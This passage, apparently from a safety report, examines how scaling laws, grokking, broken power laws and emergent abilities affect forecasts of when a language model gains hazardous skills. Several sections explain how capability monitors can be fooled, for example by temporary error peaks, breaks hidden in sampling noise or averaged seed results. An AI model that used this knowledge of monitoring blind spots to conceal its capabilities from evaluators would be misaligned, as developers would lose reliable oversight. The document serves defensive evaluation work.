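By a rough calculation, ordinary pretraining is far from that regime. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Text with a loss of 2 nats per token carries about 2.9 bits per token, so the model can store roughly 10 billion tokens' worth. Developers train models of this size on trillions of tokens, mostly used once or a few times. The peak is therefore unlikely to affect the main curve of a large run. It is more likely to affect the smallest models in a series trained on nested datasets, if developers train them for many passes to make up for the lack of text.

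### What a temporary decline would do to a monitor

Suppose the unregularized linear learner becomes dangerous when its excess error falls below 0.3, which happens at 185 examples. A developer who tests it at 20, 50 and 90 examples would measure excess errors of 0.86, 0.76 and 2.6. The developer would reasonably conclude that more data is making the model worse, and would miss the point at which it becomes dangerous.

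Measurements taken just after the peak cause the opposite mistake. A power law fitted to the errors at 110 and 150 examples is far too steep, because error falls faster during the recovery from the peak than at the normal rate of learning. The fit predicts that the excess error will fall below 0.1 at about 200 examples, but the true figure is 351. A warning based on this fit would therefore give a date that is much too early.

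A decline in a hazardous skill is weak evidence of safety. The easiest check is to repeat the measurement on a model trained with stronger regularization or stopped earlier in training. If the decline disappears, the way the model was fitted probably caused it, and the skill may return with more data.

Dipping, by contrast, is permanent. Loog and Viering identify two conditions for it: no model available to the learner quite fits the problem, and the learner optimizes something other than the test score. Language models plausibly meet both, as training minimizes next-token loss while the tests score answers to biology or hacking questions. That doesn't mean they will dip, but a monitor can't assume that every decline on such a test is temporary.

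### Grokking and the critical dataset size

More data can also change what kind of solution a network learns. The best-known example is grokking, which Power and colleagues discovered in 2021. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) recounts how a network first memorized its training examples, with near-perfect accuracy on them and poor accuracy on new ones. Its training loss was low and stable, so it appeared to have finished learning. With much more training, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly perfect. A standard task for grokking is modular addition, where the network has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number.

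Varma and colleagues explain this as a competition between two mechanisms, or circuits, inside the network. One memorizes the individual answers and the other carries out a general method. Both can give the right answers on the training set. The outcome depends on weight decay, a standard form of regularization that pushes parameters toward zero. Confident answers lower the training loss but usually require larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. Training therefore gradually shifts strength toward the more efficient circuit, the one that reaches a given level of confidence with smaller parameters.

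Memorizing gets less efficient as the dataset grows, because each additional example needs its own storage. The general method already handles new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. The two are equally efficient at the critical dataset size. If memorizing required one unit of storage per example and the general method required 500 units in total, the critical size would be 500 examples. A network trained on far fewer examples than the critical size memorizes them, and further training doesn't help it generalize, while one trained on far more eventually generalizes. Generalization comes late in grokking for a separate reason, which is that the network learns the general method more slowly than it memorizes.

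A small simulation with these ingredients reproduced the delayed improvement. The improvement never came when the researchers made the general circuit less efficient, and it came without delay when they made both circuits equally fast to learn. The simulation used fixed lookup tables in place of learned circuits, so it shows that these ingredients are enough to produce the delay, but not that real networks work this way.

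Stronger evidence for the theory is that it predicted two effects nobody had reported. In "ungrokking," the researchers took a network that already generalized and continued training it on a dataset below the critical size. The network went back to memorizing, and its accuracy on new examples fell sharply. In "semi-grokking," they trained a network on a dataset close to the critical size. Its accuracy on new examples improved late and only partly, reaching 83 percent in one case. The critical size is therefore more a range than an exact number.

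Grokking can cause a monitor to miss a capability in two ways. If every test model trains on less than the critical amount of data, the learning curve stays near chance, with no sign of the later jump. A model trained on enough data but for too few steps can also look as though it has only memorized, although it would generalize with more training. Testing each model at several points in training, and looking for late gains after the training loss has flattened, would help with the second problem. Signals inside the network may help with both, and a later section covers forecasts based on them.

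### Does a critical size exist for language models?

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found that simple language models generalized only above a critical amount of data, though the transition was smoother on language datasets. A smoother transition helps forecasting because it leaves more of a slope to measure. However, the models were small, and the researchers designed the setup to produce grokking reliably by rescaling the models' initial parameters and adjusting weight decay.

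Researchers disagree about whether the critical data size rises or falls as models grow. Zhu and colleagues found that larger language models need more data before they generalize. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports the reverse for modular addition, where larger models reached near-perfect accuracy with less data. The tasks and training setups differ, so both may be right. A developer who measures the critical size in small models therefore can't safely assume either trend when extrapolating to a new skill in a new, larger model.

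Estimating the critical size from memory capacity has a similar problem. Morris and colleagues describe the change from memorizing to generalizing on text as grokking, and say it happens when the model's capacity fills up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which treats grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing, measured a capacity of about 0.78 bits per parameter in six very small transformers, less than a quarter of the figure from Morris and colleagues. The measurement used random data of eight sizes and two seeds per model, and it counted only what each model managed to store, so the true limit could be higher. A developer who used the wrong figure could still misplace the transition by a factor of four or five.

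### A scaling formula that allows breaks

If curves can bend, an obvious remedy is a formula that bends too. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed one from astrophysics. It joins several power laws smoothly:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that the factors for all n breaks are multiplied together. The letters n and d have new meanings here:

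- y is the error or another measure of performance, and x is the quantity that grows, such as the number of training examples.
- n is the number of breaks, so the curve has n + 1 nearly straight segments on logarithmic axes.
- a is the limit that y approaches as x grows without bound.
- b sets the overall height of the curve.
- c₀ sets the slope of the first segment. If the curve starts flat at chance level, c₀ is zero and b is the error of random guessing minus a.
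- cᵢ is the change in slope at break i. A positive value makes the error fall faster, and a negative value makes it fall more slowly or rise.
- dᵢ is the value of x at which break i occurs.
- fᵢ sets how gradual the break is. Small values give a sharp corner and large values a wide bend.

When x is far below dᵢ, the factor for break i is almost exactly 1, so it barely affects the curve. When x is far above dᵢ, the factor is close to (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which changes the exponent by cᵢ. With no breaks, the formula becomes the three-constant power law from the previous section. Each break adds three constants, so a curve with one break has six.

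The formula can describe a double-descent peak, using one break to turn the curve upward and another to turn it down again. It can also describe a flat start followed by improvement, a shape that Lee and colleagues say is common in scaling data. But with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is very weak evidence for it. The test is how well it predicts results beyond the data it was fitted to.

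### Its record on larger datasets

Caballero and colleagues compared the formula with four simpler ones on an existing collection of curves. They fitted each formula to results from the smaller datasets and scored its predictions for larger ones. Their formula was the most accurate on 50 of 72 image-classification curves (69 percent) and 15 of 20 language curves (75 percent). The next best formula was the most accurate on 14 percent of the image curves, and none of the simpler formulas was the most accurate on more than 10 percent of the language curves.

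The broken law was the most accurate formula overall, but its accuracy varied widely between tasks. On 17 of the 18 ImageNet curves, its typical projection was within 1 percent of the measured error rate. On one curve for recognizing Caltech101 images from ten examples per class, it was off by about 24 percent, compared with 13 percent for a plain power law. On unit conversion, a language task, its error was about seven times that of the best rival, although both errors were small. A monitor could reasonably use the broken law by default and still compare its projections with those of simpler formulas.

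A forecaster can also choose the wrong number of breaks. The suggested method is to set aside the few measurements taken with the most training data, fit the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keep the version that best predicts the measurements set aside. This works only if the measurements already contain signs of the break. In most of the published tests, the plotted range included or bordered a single break, so the tests are better evidence about projecting from data near a break than about predicting a distant one.

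Variation between training runs also makes scores harder to predict. For some tasks, results from seven sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were enough to predict the score of the eighth and largest. For many others, scores varied much more between random seeds, and Caballero and colleagues say they would have needed considerably more than seven data points to make a prediction. They found this variation larger when the number of parameters grew than when the dataset did, which slightly favors staged-data monitoring.

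### The limit on projecting past a sharp break

The formula only partly passed the test that is most informative for a safety team. Caballero and colleagues trained a tiny one-block transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples. At around 415 examples, the curve breaks and the error starts to fall much faster. They averaged the results of more than 1,000 models with different seeds at each dataset size, so their data was far cleaner than anyone will have for a large model.

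Even so, they could project the curve accurately only if the fit included training runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the size at which the break occurs. To test whether more seeds would solve the problem, they generated noise-free points from the fitted formula, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, and refitted the formula to them. The projection still failed unless the points reached about 415 examples, which is close to the break.

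They also conclude that no current method can project past another sharp break if it lies far beyond the largest measurement, and that measurements from well before a sharp break often add nothing to a projection made after it, although the paper gives some exceptions. Years of data from the flat part of a curve might therefore be of little use in predicting the steep part.

### How a break hides in sampling noise

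A made-up curve shows why the early measurements help so little. Take a skill whose error rate after x training examples is

error = 0.9·(1 + (x/415)^10)^(−0.3)

This is the broken law with a = 0, b = 0.9, c₀ = 0 and one sharp break (d₁ = 415, f₁ = 0.1 and c₁ = 3). Only the position of the break comes from the addition experiment, and the other constants are illustrative. The error is 0.900 at 200 examples, 0.890 at 300 and 0.172 at 720. The model improves by one percentage point between 200 and 300 examples, and at 720 it gets 83 percent of the questions right.

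On a test of 200 questions, a measured error rate near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.021. The difference between two independent tests has a standard error of about 0.031, roughly three times the 0.01 improvement that the monitor needs to detect. For that improvement to equal two standard errors, each test would need about 7,500 questions. Reusing the same questions in both tests could reduce that number, but expert-written safety tests rarely have even 1,000.

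Perfect measurements at those two points would still not be enough. A simple power law through them predicts an error of 0.87 at 720 examples. A broken law could do better only if the data identified the right constants, and many different constants give nearly the same early curve. Far below the break, the formula is approximately

error ≈ b·(1 − c₁·f₁·(x/d₁)^(1/f₁))

so a small change in slope at an early break looks almost the same as a large change at a later one. The table compares the original curve with one that breaks at 330 examples and has a tenth of the change in slope.

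| Training examples | Large change in slope, break at 415 | Small change in slope, break at 330 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 300 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| 720 | 0.172 | 0.712 |

At 300 examples the curves differ by 0.0015, and separating them by two standard errors would take more than 170,000 test questions. By 720 examples one model has largely learned the skill, while the other still fails 71 percent of the time. The curves are hard to tell apart early mainly because the break is so sharp. If f₁ were 1 instead of 0.1, with the other constants unchanged, the error would have fallen to 0.28 by 200 examples, and the slope would be easy to measure.

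### Noticing a break without projecting past it

A monitor could notice that a curve has started to bend even without being able to predict where it will go. In the first example, the error has fallen from 0.90 to 0.77 at 400 examples, a drop of more than three standard errors on a 200-question test. The error doesn't pass 0.5 until just under 500 examples, so the drop would be visible with roughly a fifth of the data needed to reach that point still to be added. If an accurate projection required 720 examples, it would come after the model had acquired the skill.

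Whether this works depends on the spacing of the tests. A developer who doubles the data between tests would measure an error rate of 0.90 at 200 examples, 0.77 at 400 and 0.13 at 800. The small drop at 400 would be the only warning before the model had nearly all of the skill at the next test. If the break came at 450 examples instead of 415, that warning would be even weaker. Closely spaced tests are practical with checkpoints from a single training run, and a developer could add more after the first unexpected drop.

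More flexible formulas have not removed the limit on extrapolation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula, still describes the variety of scaling behaviors as a major obstacle. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken scaling law to several quantities at once, such as model size, dataset size and training steps. The new formula extrapolated most accurately on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The standard formulas were not the most accurate on any task, and the runners-up were simplified versions of the new formula.

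The extended formula also made accurate projections for sparse parity, a task on which networks show no progress for the first few hundred steps. The network sees 40 bits and has to work out whether the sum of four particular bits is odd or even, without knowing which four. One projection was accurate to scales ten times larger in more than one quantity at once. But simulations without noise again showed that some of the fitted points must lie close to each break.

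The amount of data at which a curve breaks can depend on model size or the number of training steps, so a developer might reach the break with less compute in one kind of run and use it to predict where the break will fall in another. Snell and colleagues did something similar by using fine-tuning to make a skill appear early. For hazardous skills in large models, nobody has yet shown that the position of a break shifts regularly enough for this to work.

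## Whether abilities appear abruptly, and whether loss predicts them

When a skill appears abruptly, earlier test scores give almost no basis for predicting it, so it matters how often language models gain skills this way. Researchers have argued since 2022 about emergence, in which a task score stays at chance level and then rises steeply. If these rises reflect sudden changes in the models, testing models trained on little data can't rule out much about what they will be able to do with more. If the rises result from how researchers score the tests, a finer score would show the skill building up in advance. Pretraining loss, which developers can forecast fairly well, might then indicate when the skill will become usable.

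### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. LaMDA, a Google model, improved sharply at about 10²³. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

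Relying on a flat curve is risky because an ability that hasn't improved as models grew can still appear with more scale. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. But PaLM, a later Google model of the same general type, did better than chance after training with about eight times the compute.

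These examples mostly involve larger models rather than more data. Wei and colleagues plotted scores against compute because many developers had trained every model size on the same number of training examples. They also caution that better training data can lower the scale at which an ability appears.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

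exact-match score ≈ p^L

The table shows the result for answers of ten tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The step from 0.50 to 0.80 is twice as large as the step from 0.80 to 0.95, but it raises the exact-match score by 11 points, while the smaller step raises it by 49. The weakest model would have an 82 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test, so testers would probably conclude that it can't do the task.

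Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One is exact match, and the other gives full credit when the correct option gets the highest probability and none otherwise. The researchers also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

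The same arithmetic suggests a better way to forecast. If ℓ is the loss per token on the correct answer, then p = e^(−ℓ), and

−ln(exact-match score) ≈ L·ℓ

When the loss follows a power law, so does the left-hand side. Suppose ℓ starts at 0.69 nats and halves with every tenfold increase in data. The exact-match scores at four successive data sizes are then 0.1, 3, 18 and 42 percent. The first tenfold increase raises the score by only about 3 percentage points, which a test with few questions may not detect. But a developer who measures the loss on correct answers at the first two data sizes could project the last two scores, as long as the power law holds.

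The weak point is the assumption that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. A model that answers half of the questions perfectly and gets every token wrong on the other half has a per-token accuracy of 50 percent, but its exact-match score is also 50 percent, instead of the 0.1 percent expected if errors were independent. A monitor therefore has to measure how the two scores are related on each task instead of calculating one from the other.

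Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers fell in small models while task scores stayed near chance. But they argued that this does not explain why the scores jump or predict the scale at which they do. They also noted that scores jump on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

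### Tasks that stay at chance under finer scores

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that changing the scoring metric doesn't remove every jump, and gives modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet as examples. It also questions the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence, which divides the overall change in score by the typical step between neighboring model sizes. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence, even though the last model scores far higher than the others.

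The best evidence that some abilities do appear abruptly comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints roughly every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then climbed. The four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and grade-school mathematics problems in each language.

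They repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores, and the threshold remained. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25 percent. The models had only stopped being confidently wrong, so anyone monitoring them would be mistaken to treat this early improvement as growing skill.

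All three models reached the threshold at about the same loss, and at equal loss their scores were nearly equal. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a toy problem where models recall sequences from earlier in the input. Larger models gained each skill after fewer training examples, but at about the same loss as smaller ones. Different parts of the skill had different thresholds.

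A loss threshold would be very useful to a monitor, because it is easier to forecast when the loss will reach, say, 2.2 nats than when a skill will appear. However, converting the threshold into an amount of training data is imprecise. With the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, reducing the loss from 2.3 to 2.2 nats takes about 1.6 times the data, and more if the curve is approaching a floor. An error of 0.1 nats in the threshold therefore changes the predicted amount of data by at least that factor.

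The larger problem is that Du and colleagues found the threshold from models that had already crossed it. For a hazardous skill that no model has yet shown, the developer doesn't know where the threshold is, or whether there is one. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to estimate thresholds in advance (see the next section), and on four tasks their estimates were within 0.1 nats of the true value.

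Some skills also require a minimum model size, however they are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve unless it has enough layers, and presents this as a counterexample to Schaeffer and colleagues. A series of small test models could therefore stay at chance on any amount of data, while the full-size model learns the skill. This requirement doesn't predict a jump as data grows, since the number of layers stays the same throughout a training run.

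### When only the finished task matters

Exact match may be the right score for judging danger, even though it is a poor one for forecasting. If an attack on a computer network requires ten successful steps, one failed step is enough to stop it. A modest rise in the reliability of each step, from 80 to 95 percent, therefore raises the chance of completing the attack from 11 to 60 percent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is about what a score shows about mastery of the task, as well as the score's mathematical form.

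Attackers can also try more than once. A model that succeeds in 0.1 percent of attempts would succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts about 63 percent of the time, though the attacker would have to recognize the success to use it. Real attempts at the same problem tend to fail in the same way, so the true figure is usually lower. Still, a success rate that rounds to zero can matter when many attempts are practical. A partly capable model may also be enough for a skilled person who can supply the missing step.

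The dispute therefore matters less for monitoring than it seems to, because a developer can use per-step scores to see progress early and a whole-task score to decide when the capability has arrived. This works when the parts of a skill improve gradually. It doesn't help with skills like those on which Du and colleagues found models performing at chance, because the finer scores were flat too.

### The same recipe can give different results

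Both sides mostly drew their curves from one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, although all had the same training data and settings.

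The performance curve from small to large models could be smooth or could jump, depending on the seed. It jumps when one model falls in the failing cluster and the next larger one falls in the successful cluster. Using the same seed for every size doesn't remove this randomness, because the same seed produces unrelated starting states in models of different sizes. If a published curve has only one run per size, each point is a random draw, so the curve's shape is partly due to chance.

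The clusters remained under a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore disagree with both camps. They think the jumps are real, because each model either has the method or lacks it. But they find no single scale at which models learn the skill, because scale mainly changes the probability that a model learns it.

Their experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models is closer to staged-data monitoring because it varies the training data. They randomly reset the final layers of the half-billion-parameter model 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the mix, most copies scored close to zero. At 10 percent, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around the guessing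 level or higher. Much of what the successful copies learned was how to answer in the required format, so the experiment is better evidence about random variation than about knowledge.

Although the test scores of the 80 copies were split, their training losses formed a single smooth cluster. This limits the finding by Du and colleagues that models with equal loss perform equally well. They compared a few large runs, mostly on tasks where scores rise gradually. Close to a threshold, one model can have a skill that another with nearly the same loss lacks.

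Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, an open family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training, and examined ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token for a given prompt was correct. One prompt gave a string of numbers and then repeated it without the last number, which the model had to supply.

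Models of the same size learned to do this at very different points in training. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average. On a harder prompt that required working out which of two people received an object, most runs often failed even at around 124 million parameters.

The jump was visible in a continuous score here too. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighboring checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses for each prediction. They took attention patterns from the checkpoint that had the skill and imposed them on the one before it. Changing 16 of the model's attention components, called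 heads, recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the model was apparently almost ready before the jump, and the skill appeared once the model learned which tokens to attend to.

They also trained transformers on artificial problems with known attention patterns. The same simple pattern took much longer to learn when the relevant tokens were spread through a longer input, and with the longest inputs the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention toward the right pattern, the models learned it almost at once. This gives some reason to expect abrupt learning in skills that depend on a few details in a long text. But the Pythia models were all below a billion parameters and the skills were elementary, so it is unclear whether the result carries over to a skill like planning a cyberattack.

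These findings are compatible with the report in *PolyPythias* that training was largely stable across ten seeds. A run can have stable loss and average scores and still gain a particular skill much later than runs with other seeds.

### What averages hide

Averaging over seeds is normally good practice because it reduces noise, but when runs fall into two clusters, the average describes neither. In the made-up example below, successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs score zero, and more data makes success more likely.

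| Training data | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Score of the median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 units | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 units | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 8 units | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A developer training a single large model will get a score of either zero or 90 percent. The average across runs rises smoothly and looks easy to extrapolate, but no run scores the intermediate values, such as 27 or 54 percent. When one run in ten already has the skill, the average is only 9 percent, which seems safely low. The median has the opposite problem because it stays at zero until more than half of the runs succeed.

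A more useful report would give the share of runs above the danger threshold and, separately, how well those runs score. In the addition experiment, both numbers changed gradually while the most common score jumped. But successful runs first appeared abruptly, when models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. This happened well before most runs succeeded, so a single success at a small scale can be an early warning.

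It takes many training runs to find that first success. If one run in ten succeeds, ten runs have a 65 percent chance of including a success, and reaching 95 percent takes 29 runs. That is feasible for small models, but nobody will train a frontier model 29 times. Even a perfect forecast for the full-size run can therefore give only the probability that the model will have the skill. If one model lacks the skill, its developer also can't assume that a second model trained with the same recipe will lack it.

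Baherwani and colleagues found that a model learned different prompts of the same kind at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts rises more gradually than the response to any one of them. This resembles Novikov's argument about average loss, and it should make broad skills easier to forecast. Averaging smooths performance less on a hazardous task that depends on a few specific steps.

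### How often loss predicts task scores

If loss is to stand in for a hazardous skill, task scores have to follow it in a regular way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested this on published results for 46 tasks. They looked for the pattern that earlier researchers had proposed, in which the score becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, fitted it well. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

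- **Inverse:** the score gets worse as loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction.
- **Noisy:** there is a trend, but individual models scatter widely around it.
- **Trendless:** the score shows no clear relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays flat and then rises along an S-shaped curve.

A monitor may only need more questions or seeds for a noisy task. A trendless task may be too hard for all the models tested, in which case it could later become a breakthrough task. The 39 percent figure comes from a single collection of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts.

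Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. Developers need a common validation text to compare models trained on different datasets, and the choice of text affects the measured loss but not the task scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, had the same relationship between loss and score when the validation text came from C4. When the validation text was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to score much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with one validation text and the C4 models looked better with the other.

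How a test is set up also affects whether a trend appears. Lourie and colleagues compared two research projects that had ten tasks and some training data in common. On CommonsenseQA, the score changed direction in one project and improved cleanly in the other. The projects used different prompts and numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A monitor that tests only a few neighboring checkpoints could easily miss a trend for the same reason.

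They suggest that better techniques may solve some of these problems, just as neural networks became much easier to train once researchers understood them better. In the meantime, a developer should check how loss relates to score for each hazardous task separately, in the setup the developer will use for the warning.

### Forecasts that worked

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short computer programs, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and registered those predictions before training ended. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a thousandfold increase in compute means about 32 times the data.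 OpenAI did not publish the actual amounts.

The method follows the logic of the exact-match calculation. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and OpenAI fitted its logarithm, averaged over problems:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. An increase in the pass rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 is barely visible on an ordinary plot, but it halves the quantity in this formula.

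OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published plot for the third-easiest group shows a very accurate prediction. The company reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It also restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. That restriction excludes skills that small models never show, which are the kind that would worry a safety team most. The result is strong evidence that developers can forecast how quickly a weak skill will improve, but not that they can forecast when a new one will appear.

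Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used a similar formula to predict how the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, would perform on grade-school mathematics problems. The formula worked over a shorter range, and forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute. A hundredfold increase in compute means 100 times the data if model size is fixed, or about ten times the data if model size and data grow together.

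Even then, predictions of the negative logarithm of the pass rate were typically off by about 10 percent. For a true pass rate of 5 percent, an error of that size means a forecast between 3.7 and 6.7 percent. The constants were far more stable when the formula used the probability that the model gave to worked solutions instead of compute, and they barely changed over a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute. However, the forecasts were no better overall, and in real use a developer would first have to predict that probability too.

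A model ladder splits the forecast into two steps. The developer trains a series of small models with different sizes and amounts of data, and uses them to predict the large model's loss on the task. A second curve, usually S-shaped, then converts that loss into a score. Suppose a four-option test has the curve

score = 0.25 + 0.65 / (1 + e^(10·(loss − 1)))

At a predicted loss of 1.5, the score is 25.4 percent, and an error of 0.05 in the loss changes it by less than half a point. At a predicted loss of 1.0, the score is 57.5 percent, and the same error changes it by 8 points. The forecast is least certain in the middle of the rise, when the model is acquiring the skill. If all the small models are still on the flat part of the curve, they also give almost no information about where the rise will begin.

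*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed curve with a small neural network trained on 144 published training runs. The network takes a model's test scores over the first 20 percent of a run, together with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80 percent. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. An S-shaped curve was off by 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss.

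The network's ranges were also nearly calibrated, with those meant to contain 80 percent of the results containing 77.6 percent. It could make forecasts for tasks that were missing from its training data, which would be valuable for a new hazard test with no past results. A warning a fifth of the way through the training run would come before most of the training had happened.

A version of the project's network that was given only past test scores was more accurate on eight of the ten main benchmarks than a version that was also given the average probability of the validation tokens. The full version, which was given each token's probability separately, was more accurate than both on all ten. Averaging therefore seems to discard most of what makes loss informative about particular skills.

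Average error can make these forecasts look more useful for safety than they are. On MMLU, the network was off by an average of 2.0 points, the S-shaped curve by 3.6, and the broken scaling law from the previous section by 4.0. Always guessing the average MMLU score from the training data was off by only 3.9 points. Most of the test models were probably too small to do much better than chance on MMLU, since even the largest Pythia model was trained with only about 2 × 10²² operations. When scores hardly change, a small average error is easy to achieve and doesn't show whether a method would predict when they will start rising sharply.

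### Why it matters that the data stays the same

Loss predicts ability best when the models being compared were trained on the same kind of data. Du and colleagues trained their models on the same text, and they warn that loss values from models trained on different texts are not directly comparable. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which factors change the relation between a model's loss on one text and its loss on other texts and tasks. They found that the pretraining data determined this relation, while model size, training settings, the method of splitting text into tokens and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect.

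In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this result as a working assumption, taking models with the same loss to have the same capabilities when the data is held fixed. They limit their method to research that improves the model, and expect research on changing the data to need other techniques. They couldn't see a reliable scaling law in the loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, and got an accurate one only with 256. A developer who tunes the small runs less thoroughly than the large one may therefore mistake poor tuning for a lack of data.

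Even with the data fixed, equal loss means only that two models should be about equally capable. It does not let us predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached, so it is useful for transferring a known threshold from one model to another but much less useful for predicting a skill that nobody has seen.

Staged-data monitoring can meet the condition if every dataset is a random sample of the same mixture. Adding data then changes only the amount of text, so the relation between loss and score should hold, apart from chance differences between seeds. Real training runs often break the condition by changing the mixture partway through, as those of Nemotron 3 Super and LLM-jp-4 did. A loss threshold measured before the change may no longer apply afterward.

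A small change in the training mixture can greatly affect one skill while barely changing the average loss. Suppose a developer adds technical documents that lower the loss on similar texts by 0.5 nats, and such texts make up 0.1 percent of the validation set. The average loss falls by 0.0005 nats. At a loss of 2.2 nats, with the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, adding about 0.2 percent more ordinary data would have the same effect on the average.

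Developers can partly correct for this by keeping the validation text fixed throughout a run and measuring loss separately on text related to each hazard. They can also train two small models, one on the old data mixture and one on the new, and compare their capability scores at equal loss. If the scores differ, the old relation between loss and capability no longer holds, and developers need to refit it before using it to issue a warning.

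## Detecting ability while ordinary test scores are still at chance

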